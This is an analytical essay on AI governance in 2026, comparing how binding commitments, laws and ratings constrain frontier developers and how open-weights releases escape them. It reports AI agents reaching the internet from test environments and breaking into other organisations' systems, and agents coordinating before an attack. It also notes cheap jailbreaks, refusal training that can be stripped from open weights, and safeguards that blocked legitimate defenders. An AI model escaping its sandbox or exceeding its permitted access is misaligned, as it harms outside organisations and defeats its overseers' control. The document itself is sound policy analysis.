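The least regulated developer is the one subject to the fewest or weakest laws. Which laws apply depends on where a company is based and where it sells, so a product can be banned in one country and unrestricted in another. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began producing sexualised images of real people from their photographs. According to an opinion piece in Geopolitical Monitor, governments responded within days, and xAI agreed to comply "in jurisdictions where it is illegal". The harm was serious, though not catastrophic, and the episode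 suggests how a company may behave when laws vary between countries and nothing else restrains it.

The developer with the fewest signed commitments is the easiest to identify, and adoption counts measure little besides signatures. But which developer has the fewest depends on which texts are counted. A list based on summits in Seoul and agreements in Brussels and Washington will make a Chinese company look unconstrained, even if it has made similar promises at home. A company may also sign a text because it already does what the text requires, in which case the signature adds nothing.

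The least cautious developer is the one that takes the fewest precautions in practice, whether or not anyone requires them. The formulas for combining risks use precautions, so caution determines the danger more directly than constraint does. Constraints matter because they can increase precautions and keep them in place when they become expensive. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute rates companies' safety practices, gives an example of precautions with little to keep them in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. All four have since weakened or dropped those promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

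The developer least secure against theft may be careful in every other respect. Someone who steals a model's trained parameters can run it without the safeguards and outside the commitments of the company that trained it, so a theft could put a dangerous model in the hands of a group that appears on no list of developers. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026 and that the FBI arrested the suspect. The arrest shows why the assessment should include security, though it does not mean that any model left the company.

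### Which developers belong in the comparison

A start-up with a small translation model may have signed no safety commitments, and no law may require it to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon. It still doesn't count as the least-constrained developer, because its model could not cause the catastrophe. Without the danger threshold, the least-constrained developer would always be some harmless company that nobody had thought to regulate.

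The threshold differs from one catastrophe to another. A model might be good enough at finding software flaws to enable a disastrous cyberattack but of little use to someone making a pathogen. More developers may therefore be above the threshold for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and the least constrained of them may be a different company in each case. There is no agreed list of the developers above any of these thresholds.

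The set of developers that matter for risk also changes over time, and rules that define their targets relative to the leading models can miss this. The Seoul commitments, for instance, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. As the leading models improve, a model that once met this definition can fall outside it without becoming any less dangerous.

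The number of developers above the threshold could grow quickly as training costs fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that training a model just above the threshold costs $1 billion today and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $333 million after one year and $37 million after three. A handful of companies could afford $1 billion, while many companies, universities and government agencies could afford $37 million. If four developers are above the threshold today and all four have adopted a rule, the rule covers every developer above the threshold. If twenty more cross it and ten of those adopt the rule, the number of adopters rises from four to fourteen, but the number of developers above the threshold that haven't adopted it rises from zero to ten.

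Rules that identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training have the same weakness. Developers learn to reach a given capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts models as capable as those it once covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, called such thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommended ways to update them and, if needed, to replace the measure itself.

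The threshold can also rise. If software companies fix the flaws a model could find, or governments improve their defences against pathogens, causing a catastrophe may require a more capable model. The set of dangerous developers then grows more slowly, or shrinks for a while. Whether it grows overall depends on whether defences improve faster than capable models become cheaper to develop, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

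### What the main instruments require

Most of the rules and commitments people cite when comparing leading developers come from five instruments. The instruments differ in what they require on catastrophic risk, and even more in what happens to a company that doesn't meet the requirements.

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, commits them to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches them. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below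 the thresholds. They also agreed to invest in protecting unreleased models from theft and from insiders.

The Seoul text would be one of the strongest existing constraints if companies had kept to all of it. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text lets approaches "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly. It sets no penalty, so the only enforcement is whatever criticism a company attracts.

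The EU's AI Act is law and applies to companies outside Europe that offer their models there. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with catastrophic risk, and that chapter concerns the few providers whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must assess and reduce risks such as help with weapons, offensive hacking and loss of human control, and they must also protect their models and report serious incidents. A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, and the Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance by other means.

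The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million.

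The EU's AI Office has moved quickly but has few staff. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest duties and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to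 the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions, though a court case would also bring publicity and legal costs. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that California support publication requirements, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. SB 53 includes the first three but does not require outside evaluation.

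President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent auditor should assess it, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all of this.

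The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves. Its content also came partly from the industry, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and circulated the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The original text had no timetable, but in December the six companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline before anyone had examined a model.

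China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, and regulators can order a service to stop. The 2025 labelling rules add to these duties. All these rules are binding, and a company that depends on the Chinese market has good reason to obey them. But they mainly govern the content that services give users, and the Interim Measures exempt research and development that is not offered to the public.

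Government requests can also constrain developers, and they fall outside all five instruments. At the US government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" before its public launch on 9 July 2026, so that officials could assess its capabilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, compare this with an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. Both requests delayed wide access to models that officials considered possibly dangerous, a greater visible effect than most signatures have had.

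Outsiders can't easily tell which companies face such requests, or on what terms. A voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the government has kept the framework confidential. In September, several advocates sent the president the ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked for its publication. Until the framework is public, any comparison of developers will leave out one of the few measures known to have changed the behavior of two of them.

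### Twelve developers in December 2026

The table compares twelve developers across the five instruments. For the Seoul commitments, it uses the original 16 signatories in the UK government's announcement. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Developer | Seoul, original signatories | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53, strictest duties | White House Accord | China's public-service rules |
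|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for services there |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for services there |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for services there |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only for services there |
| SpaceX with xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for services there |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | If above the limits | No | Only for services there |
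| Amazon | Yes | Yes | If above the limits | No | Only for services there |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | If above the limits | No | Only for services there |
| Alibaba | No | No | If above the limits | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | If above the limits | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No | If above the limits | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | If above the limits | No | Yes |

SpaceX now owns xAI, which had signed the Seoul and EU texts under its own name. Z.ai signed at Seoul under its former name, Zhipu. The sixth signatory of the Accord was Nvidia, which is better known for making the chips that other companies use to train their models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the Accord, but neither company signed.

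Companies marked "No" in the EU column, including Meta and the Chinese companies, are still subject to the AI Act for models they offer in the EU. Meta refused the whole Code, saying that it set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. A company that refuses gives up the legal certainty that signatories gain, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and regulators may well examine it more closely. In practice the law is harder to apply to a company with no staff or assets in Europe, so DeepSeek is probably freer than Meta even though both are marked "No".

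Judged only by what they have signed, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are the least constrained of the twelve developers. All three face binding rules in China, but those rules contain little about weapons or loss of control.

### How safe the companies are in practice

The best-known ratings of company practice come from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for stricter limits on powerful AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents and companies' questionnaire answers up to 3 June and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven independent experts then graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

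No company did well in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, just short of the 2.7 for a B−. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth, followed by Z.ai and Alibaba. The experts failed xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. On existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of very advanced systems, the Future of Life Institute's summary shows an F for six of the nine companies and no grade above a D+.

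The panel's judgements are only partly about caution. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive company would score poorly. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so no one else can check how much they disagreed. None of the six domains is devoted to security against theft. The index also does not grade Microsoft, Amazon or Moonshot, and Moonshot is one of the three companies with the fewest signatures.

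Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

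All four developers have the same entries in the table above. They signed the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the EU Code and, two months after the test, the White House Accord. Yet Google's and xAI's models were far easier to misuse for help with a weapon than the other two developers' models. Google also ranked third in the safety index, well above xAI, which failed. Good documents and governance evidently did not guarantee strong safeguards on the model. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard built entirely from defences that at least one developer already uses, so Google and xAI could probably have closed much of the gap with known methods.

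The spread extends beyond those four. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weights models performing worst.

### Cases that test the definition

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, whose central promise was to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found no framework from the company more than a year after that deadline. The signature had no visible effect on this point, and by the definition of a constraint it should count for little. But the institute's panel also ranked Z.ai fifth, above two companies with more signatures, and credited it with greater openness than its Chinese peers and some working measures for responding to incidents. Z.ai is therefore less constrained than its signature suggests and, on the panel's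 evidence, more careful than some companies that have signed more.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code's three chapters and called the rest "overreach". Someone counting chapters would give it a third of Mistral's score. But that chapter is the relevant one for catastrophic risk, so on that risk xAI accepted the same terms as Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its practices differ, however. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a model that crosses a danger threshold to a decision about releasing it. The chapter will be a strong constraint if the AI Office enforces it, because xAI has a great deal to change, but without enforcement xAI's signature will mean about as little as Z.ai's.

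Chinese companies face strict rules on content. A Chinese developer may have to satisfy regulators before it can open a chatbot to the public, which no US federal law requires of OpenAI. In that respect it is among the most tightly regulated developers in the world. The same rules do much less to prevent a catastrophe involving a weapon or a loss of control. The Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, and its reviewers describe complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced systems. Regulation does not fully explain the grades, because DeepSeek works under the same national rules as the other two but was the only one of the three to fail.

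This criticism may be somewhat unfair to the companies. A firm that expects its government to decide when a model is too dangerous has less reason to write its own thresholds, and Chinese regulators could stop a service faster than any American agency could. But that power protects against catastrophe only if officials test for the relevant dangers and act in time. Published rules about content give little evidence of whether they would.

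**A leading developer may keep its best model to itself.** Suppose a company trains a model far more capable than anything on sale and uses it only internally, to write software and run experiments. China's Interim Measures would not apply, because the company offers no public service. The EU's duties attach mainly to models placed on the European market. If a government asked the company to delay release, its staff could still use the model. SB 53 reaches further than most, because it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. The Seoul commitments and the Accord also cover training, but they carry no penalties.

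Outsiders are unlikely to misuse a model that stays inside the company, unless somebody steals it. Loss of control is still a risk, because an internal model may have access to the company's code, computers and other models. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. A company with a "Yes" in almost every column could be the least constrained developer with respect to loss of control, because it has the widest gap between its internal and released models.

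Applied strictly, the definition picks out different companies for different dangers. For misuse of a released model, DeepSeek is the strongest candidate among the twelve because it has none of the three voluntary commitments and a failing grade for practice. Moonshot could be close behind. Whether either is above the danger threshold depends on the catastrophe. For loss of control over an unreleased model, the candidates are among the leading developers.

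### When the committed developers cause the trouble

The events of 2026 are the best evidence against concentrating on holdouts. Several of the companies with the most commitments found that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Google confirmed a similar problem in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In the OpenAI case, agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the agents had communicated and worked together before the attack.

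Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), attributed the incidents it examined partly to a misconfiguration. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models discounted signs that the targets were real. Ordinary engineering failed as well as the models' judgement, at the company the index ranked first.

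All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and three had signed the EU Code. These texts require them to assess risks and protect their models, but evidently did not ensure that a test environment was sealed. The signatories were hardly more constrained than anyone else with respect to this hazard. The Accord, which followed within weeks, addresses it directly by committing signatories to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Whether that changes their conduct will depend largely on the auditors.

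Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first serious test of the EU AI Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In Washington, the administration's AI task force has asked one of its members to set up a system for reporting incidents, Hashim and Irwin report. So the committed developers are also the ones that regulators can most easily question, while a break-in by a model from a company outside these arrangements might never come to light.

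The incidents do not show that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are more dangerous than other developers, because these companies run demanding security tests on very capable models and published what went wrong. The absence of similar reports from DeepSeek or Mistral could mean that their models did nothing of the kind, that the companies ran fewer such tests, or that they did not notice or disclose the results. A count of known incidents would penalise companies for disclosing them, much as a count of signatures rewards companies for promises that take little effort to make.

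Even so, the incidents weaken the claim that the least-constrained developer sets the level of risk. When hazards are mostly independent, a very capable, fairly careful company may add more to the total than a careless one with weaker models. Suppose four leaders each carry a yearly risk of 2% and eight other developers each carry 0.25%. The leaders account for 8 of the 10 percentage points. A rule that halved the risk at the four leaders would remove about 4 points, while the same rule at the other eight would remove only 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how adoption by four leaders could matter more than adoption by the other eight developers.

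If capability became cheaper and the eight others reached the leaders' present level without their precautions, each might carry a risk of 3% or 4%, and those eight would then account for most of the danger. A rule that binds only today's leaders could therefore work well now and poorly in a few years, even if the number of adopters stayed the same.

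## How one open-weights release can escape many rules

After launch, a developer that runs its model only on its own servers can still watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, repair broken safeguards, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the model's weights.

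### What publication makes permanent

Anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on, so deleting the original page does not remove the copies. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the download page for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, records 410,074 downloads in one month and lists 37 versions with reduced numerical precision, mostly made to run on less hardware. Far fewer people may have the model, since one person or automated system can download a file many times, but Z.ai could not retrieve every copy.

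A person who runs a model on their own machines sends nothing back to the developer. Hospitals and banks value this privacy, and criminals would too. The remaining safeguards are mainly inside the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. AISI says people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

A national government could still forbid its residents to run a particular model, and most companies would obey, but someone planning an attack already intends to break more serious laws. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk at certain chokepoints. Hardware might be one, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, so most users would have to rent servers from companies that a government can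 regulate. That obstacle may not last, since Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on adoption counts here has three premises:

1. A model passes the danger threshold for some catastrophe.
2. One developer publishes that model's weights.
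3. The rules that other developers have adopted govern only their own models and conduct.

Once one developer openly releases the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, other developers' rules no longer limit access to that capability. Even if nine out of ten developers comply perfectly, a person refused by all nine could download the tenth developer's model. A measure based on market or capability share could also miss the release, because the publisher may hold only a small share.

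The conclusion is only about access, which is one part of total risk. The nine developers' rules still make them less likely to lose control of their own systems, and still limit access to any model more capable than the published one. Few people would dispute the third premise. The disagreements are over whether published models are dangerous enough to matter and whether somebody will publish one that is.

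### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weights models and closed models (those whose weights are private) in time. They take an open-weights model, find a leading closed model that performs about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weights models trail closed ones in hacking skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in websites, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI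 therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of general capability. In October 2025 it estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months. On 29 May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. On its separate cyber capability index, it found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

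The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI had found a longer overall lag of about eight months for DeepSeek's model in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

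| Who | When | Capability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | 3 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
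| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Epoch AI's figures show open models further behind in cyber capability than in general capability, but CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 show the opposite. The choice of tests seems to matter at least as much as the subject. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 and GPT-5.5 at 81. On a private set that developers could not have trained on, the scores were 42 and 78. An index that relies on public tests may therefore make the gap look smaller than it is. AISI also found a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones, although it had fewer long tasks and regards that comparison as weaker evidence.

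The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a general capability score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little. The cyber estimates from AISI and Epoch AI disagree by more than the table suggests, because AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from around February 2026, while Epoch AI matched the stronger GLM-5.3 with closed models from about the same time.

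The true gap is larger than most of these figures because they leave out unreleased models. A closed developer has a working model for some time before selling it, and may never sell it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too powerful to release to the public. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. Describing GLM-5.2 as "four months behind" a public model does not show how far it was behind Mythos Preview.

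Open developers also hold models back before publication, so only the difference in holding times adjusts the lag. If the closed developer waits two months and the open one two weeks, a published lag of four months means a lag of five and a half months between the finished models.

### Z.ai's two releases

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that the company had announced the model shortly after Anthropic suspended access to its flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export-control directive. GLM-5.2 was much less capable than the suspended models, so the directive still kept their additional capability out of reach. The release gave the public roughly the cyber capability that Opus 4.6 had offered in February.

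CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own servers, which it could do without Z.ai's help. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. In a separate test by the nonprofit SaferAI, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

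These tests measure what a person can get by typing requests. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Stronger refusals would have helped, but mainly against people who lacked the skill to alter the model or find an altered copy.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. It has since published the weights. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, and a two-week delay is more than many signatories of such texts have visibly done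 for an open model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep those restrictions in place for as long as they wish.

GLM-5.3 uses the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from further training. Z.ai says cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. In the company's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24 to 54. On ExploitGym, a harder set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

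A model that is safely below the danger threshold when its developer publishes it might cross the threshold later if someone else trains it further, which complicates the idea of checking models before release. Z.ai's second model shows how much more capability training could add to the first, whose weights were already public. Another group with enough money and expertise could in principle have done similar training on those weights without asking anyone. Few groups may be able to do this today, since Z.ai had to build a large collection of practice environments and used AI agents to help.

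### Whether the White House framework covers open models

The executive order behind the confidential White House framework says that nothing in the framework authorises mandatory licensing or approval before a model's release, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The best evidence about whether the framework covers open models comes from people briefed by officials.

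Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework, as described to reporters, defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Participating developers give the government 30 days to review a covered model before launch. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported plans to include open-weights models in the testing. The framework's text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether this change was made.

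Including open models in the framework would make a difference to American developers that publish weights, but less to Chinese ones, because the framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that China "doesn't care about that". The administration also considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open models, but backed off for now after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Even a ban that kept the models out of American companies' products could not have removed the files from computers in other countries.

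### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may soon be able to publish a model above the danger threshold. Even if each decides carefully whether to publish, it may be likely that at least one will. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the step affects everyone, and each of them may misjudge its consequences.

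If n developers decide independently, and each would release with probability p, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Developers able to release | Each releases with probability 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |

The "curse" is that the developer who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the value of acting. Suppose that publishing a certain model would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each developer independently estimates that value, with an error that has mean zero and standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. With ten developers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 82%, even though none of them is reckless or biased.

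One remedy is for each developer to demand stronger evidence when others could also act. In this example, the group's chance of a wrong release would fall back to 16% if each of the ten developers published only when its estimate exceeded about 1.1, instead of zero. Another remedy is to vote. If the ten published only with a majority, the chance would be about 0.2%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue for a principle of conformity along these lines, under which people in such a situation should give weight to what the rest of the group would do. The drawback is that a group can also be wrong to hold back, in which case a lone developer who published would benefit everyone.

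Developers' judgements, like their hazards, are probably correlated, so the chance that at least one publishes is smaller than the formula implies. If their judgements were identical, a release would be no more likely with ten developers than with one. But the first release may persuade others that holding back has become pointless.

A larger problem in applying the theory to AI is that some developers publish as a matter of strategy. The most capable open-weights models include GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, according to Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. For developers like these, p may be nearer to 90% than to 5%. If nine developers each had a 5% chance of publishing and a tenth developer had a 90% chance, the chance that at least one would publish would be 94%. If the nine adopted a rule that reduced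 their chances to zero, that figure would fall only to 90%, because one developer carries most of the risk, as in Case 2.

The unilateralist's curse is easy to confuse with weakest-link risk. The curse comes from the number of independent decisions, so it can arise even among developers who are all equally careful. Adding an eleventh developer with the same standards as the other ten makes a release more likely, but it doesn't change the risk under the strict weakest-link rule, which depends only on the lowest standard.

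The two problems can occur one after the other. Ten independent decisions determine whether anyone publishes. Once someone does, an attacker can choose that model, so protection against misuse of the capability falls to its level however careful the other developers are. The two problems also need different remedies. A shared review or a vote can correct an honest error of judgement, but a company that publishes to win customers has to agree to change its business, or a government has to force it to.

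### How much a release adds to the danger

Open-weights models matter to this argument only above the danger threshold, and the evidence that any has reached it is weak. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before its planned open release. They report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. They took this to mean that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access, though the simulated network had no active defenders. On ExploitBench, the model never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

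GLM-5.3 is probably a bigger step. Epoch AI reported in October that the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Firefox developers had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet delivered them to users, and an attack needed only one click from the victim. An organised gang could easily afford such attacks. They are still far from a harm that societies could not recover from, and cyber tests provide no evidence about biological weapons. On present evidence, then, the first premise of the argument is a forecast about future models, which falling costs and further training by third parties make plausible.

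Closed models can also help attackers. FAR.AI's tests showed that outsiders could break the safeguards of two leading closed models for less than $300 each. An attacker who can already get dangerous help from such a model gains less from an open one, so comparing an open release with a perfectly protected closed model exaggerates the release's effect. But the developer of a closed model can patch the weakness, and may notice the attacker and close the account. An open model also costs less to use. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models.

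Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests as if they came from an attacker. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offers free scans to people who maintain open-source software. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

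Both points are reasonable, and the Hugging Face case is good evidence that overly strict safeguards have drawbacks, but it doesn't settle whether every new capability should be public. A closed developer could give vetted investigators a version with fewer restrictions, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 before publishing it. This would leave out small organisations that nobody has thought to vet, and open models may be their only practical defence.

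### What adoption by the leaders buys

If leading developers restrict a dangerous capability and an open model later matches it, the restriction has delayed public access. AISI calls this delay preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. The estimates above suggest it lasts four to eight months for a model that goes on sale, and longer for one its developer held back.

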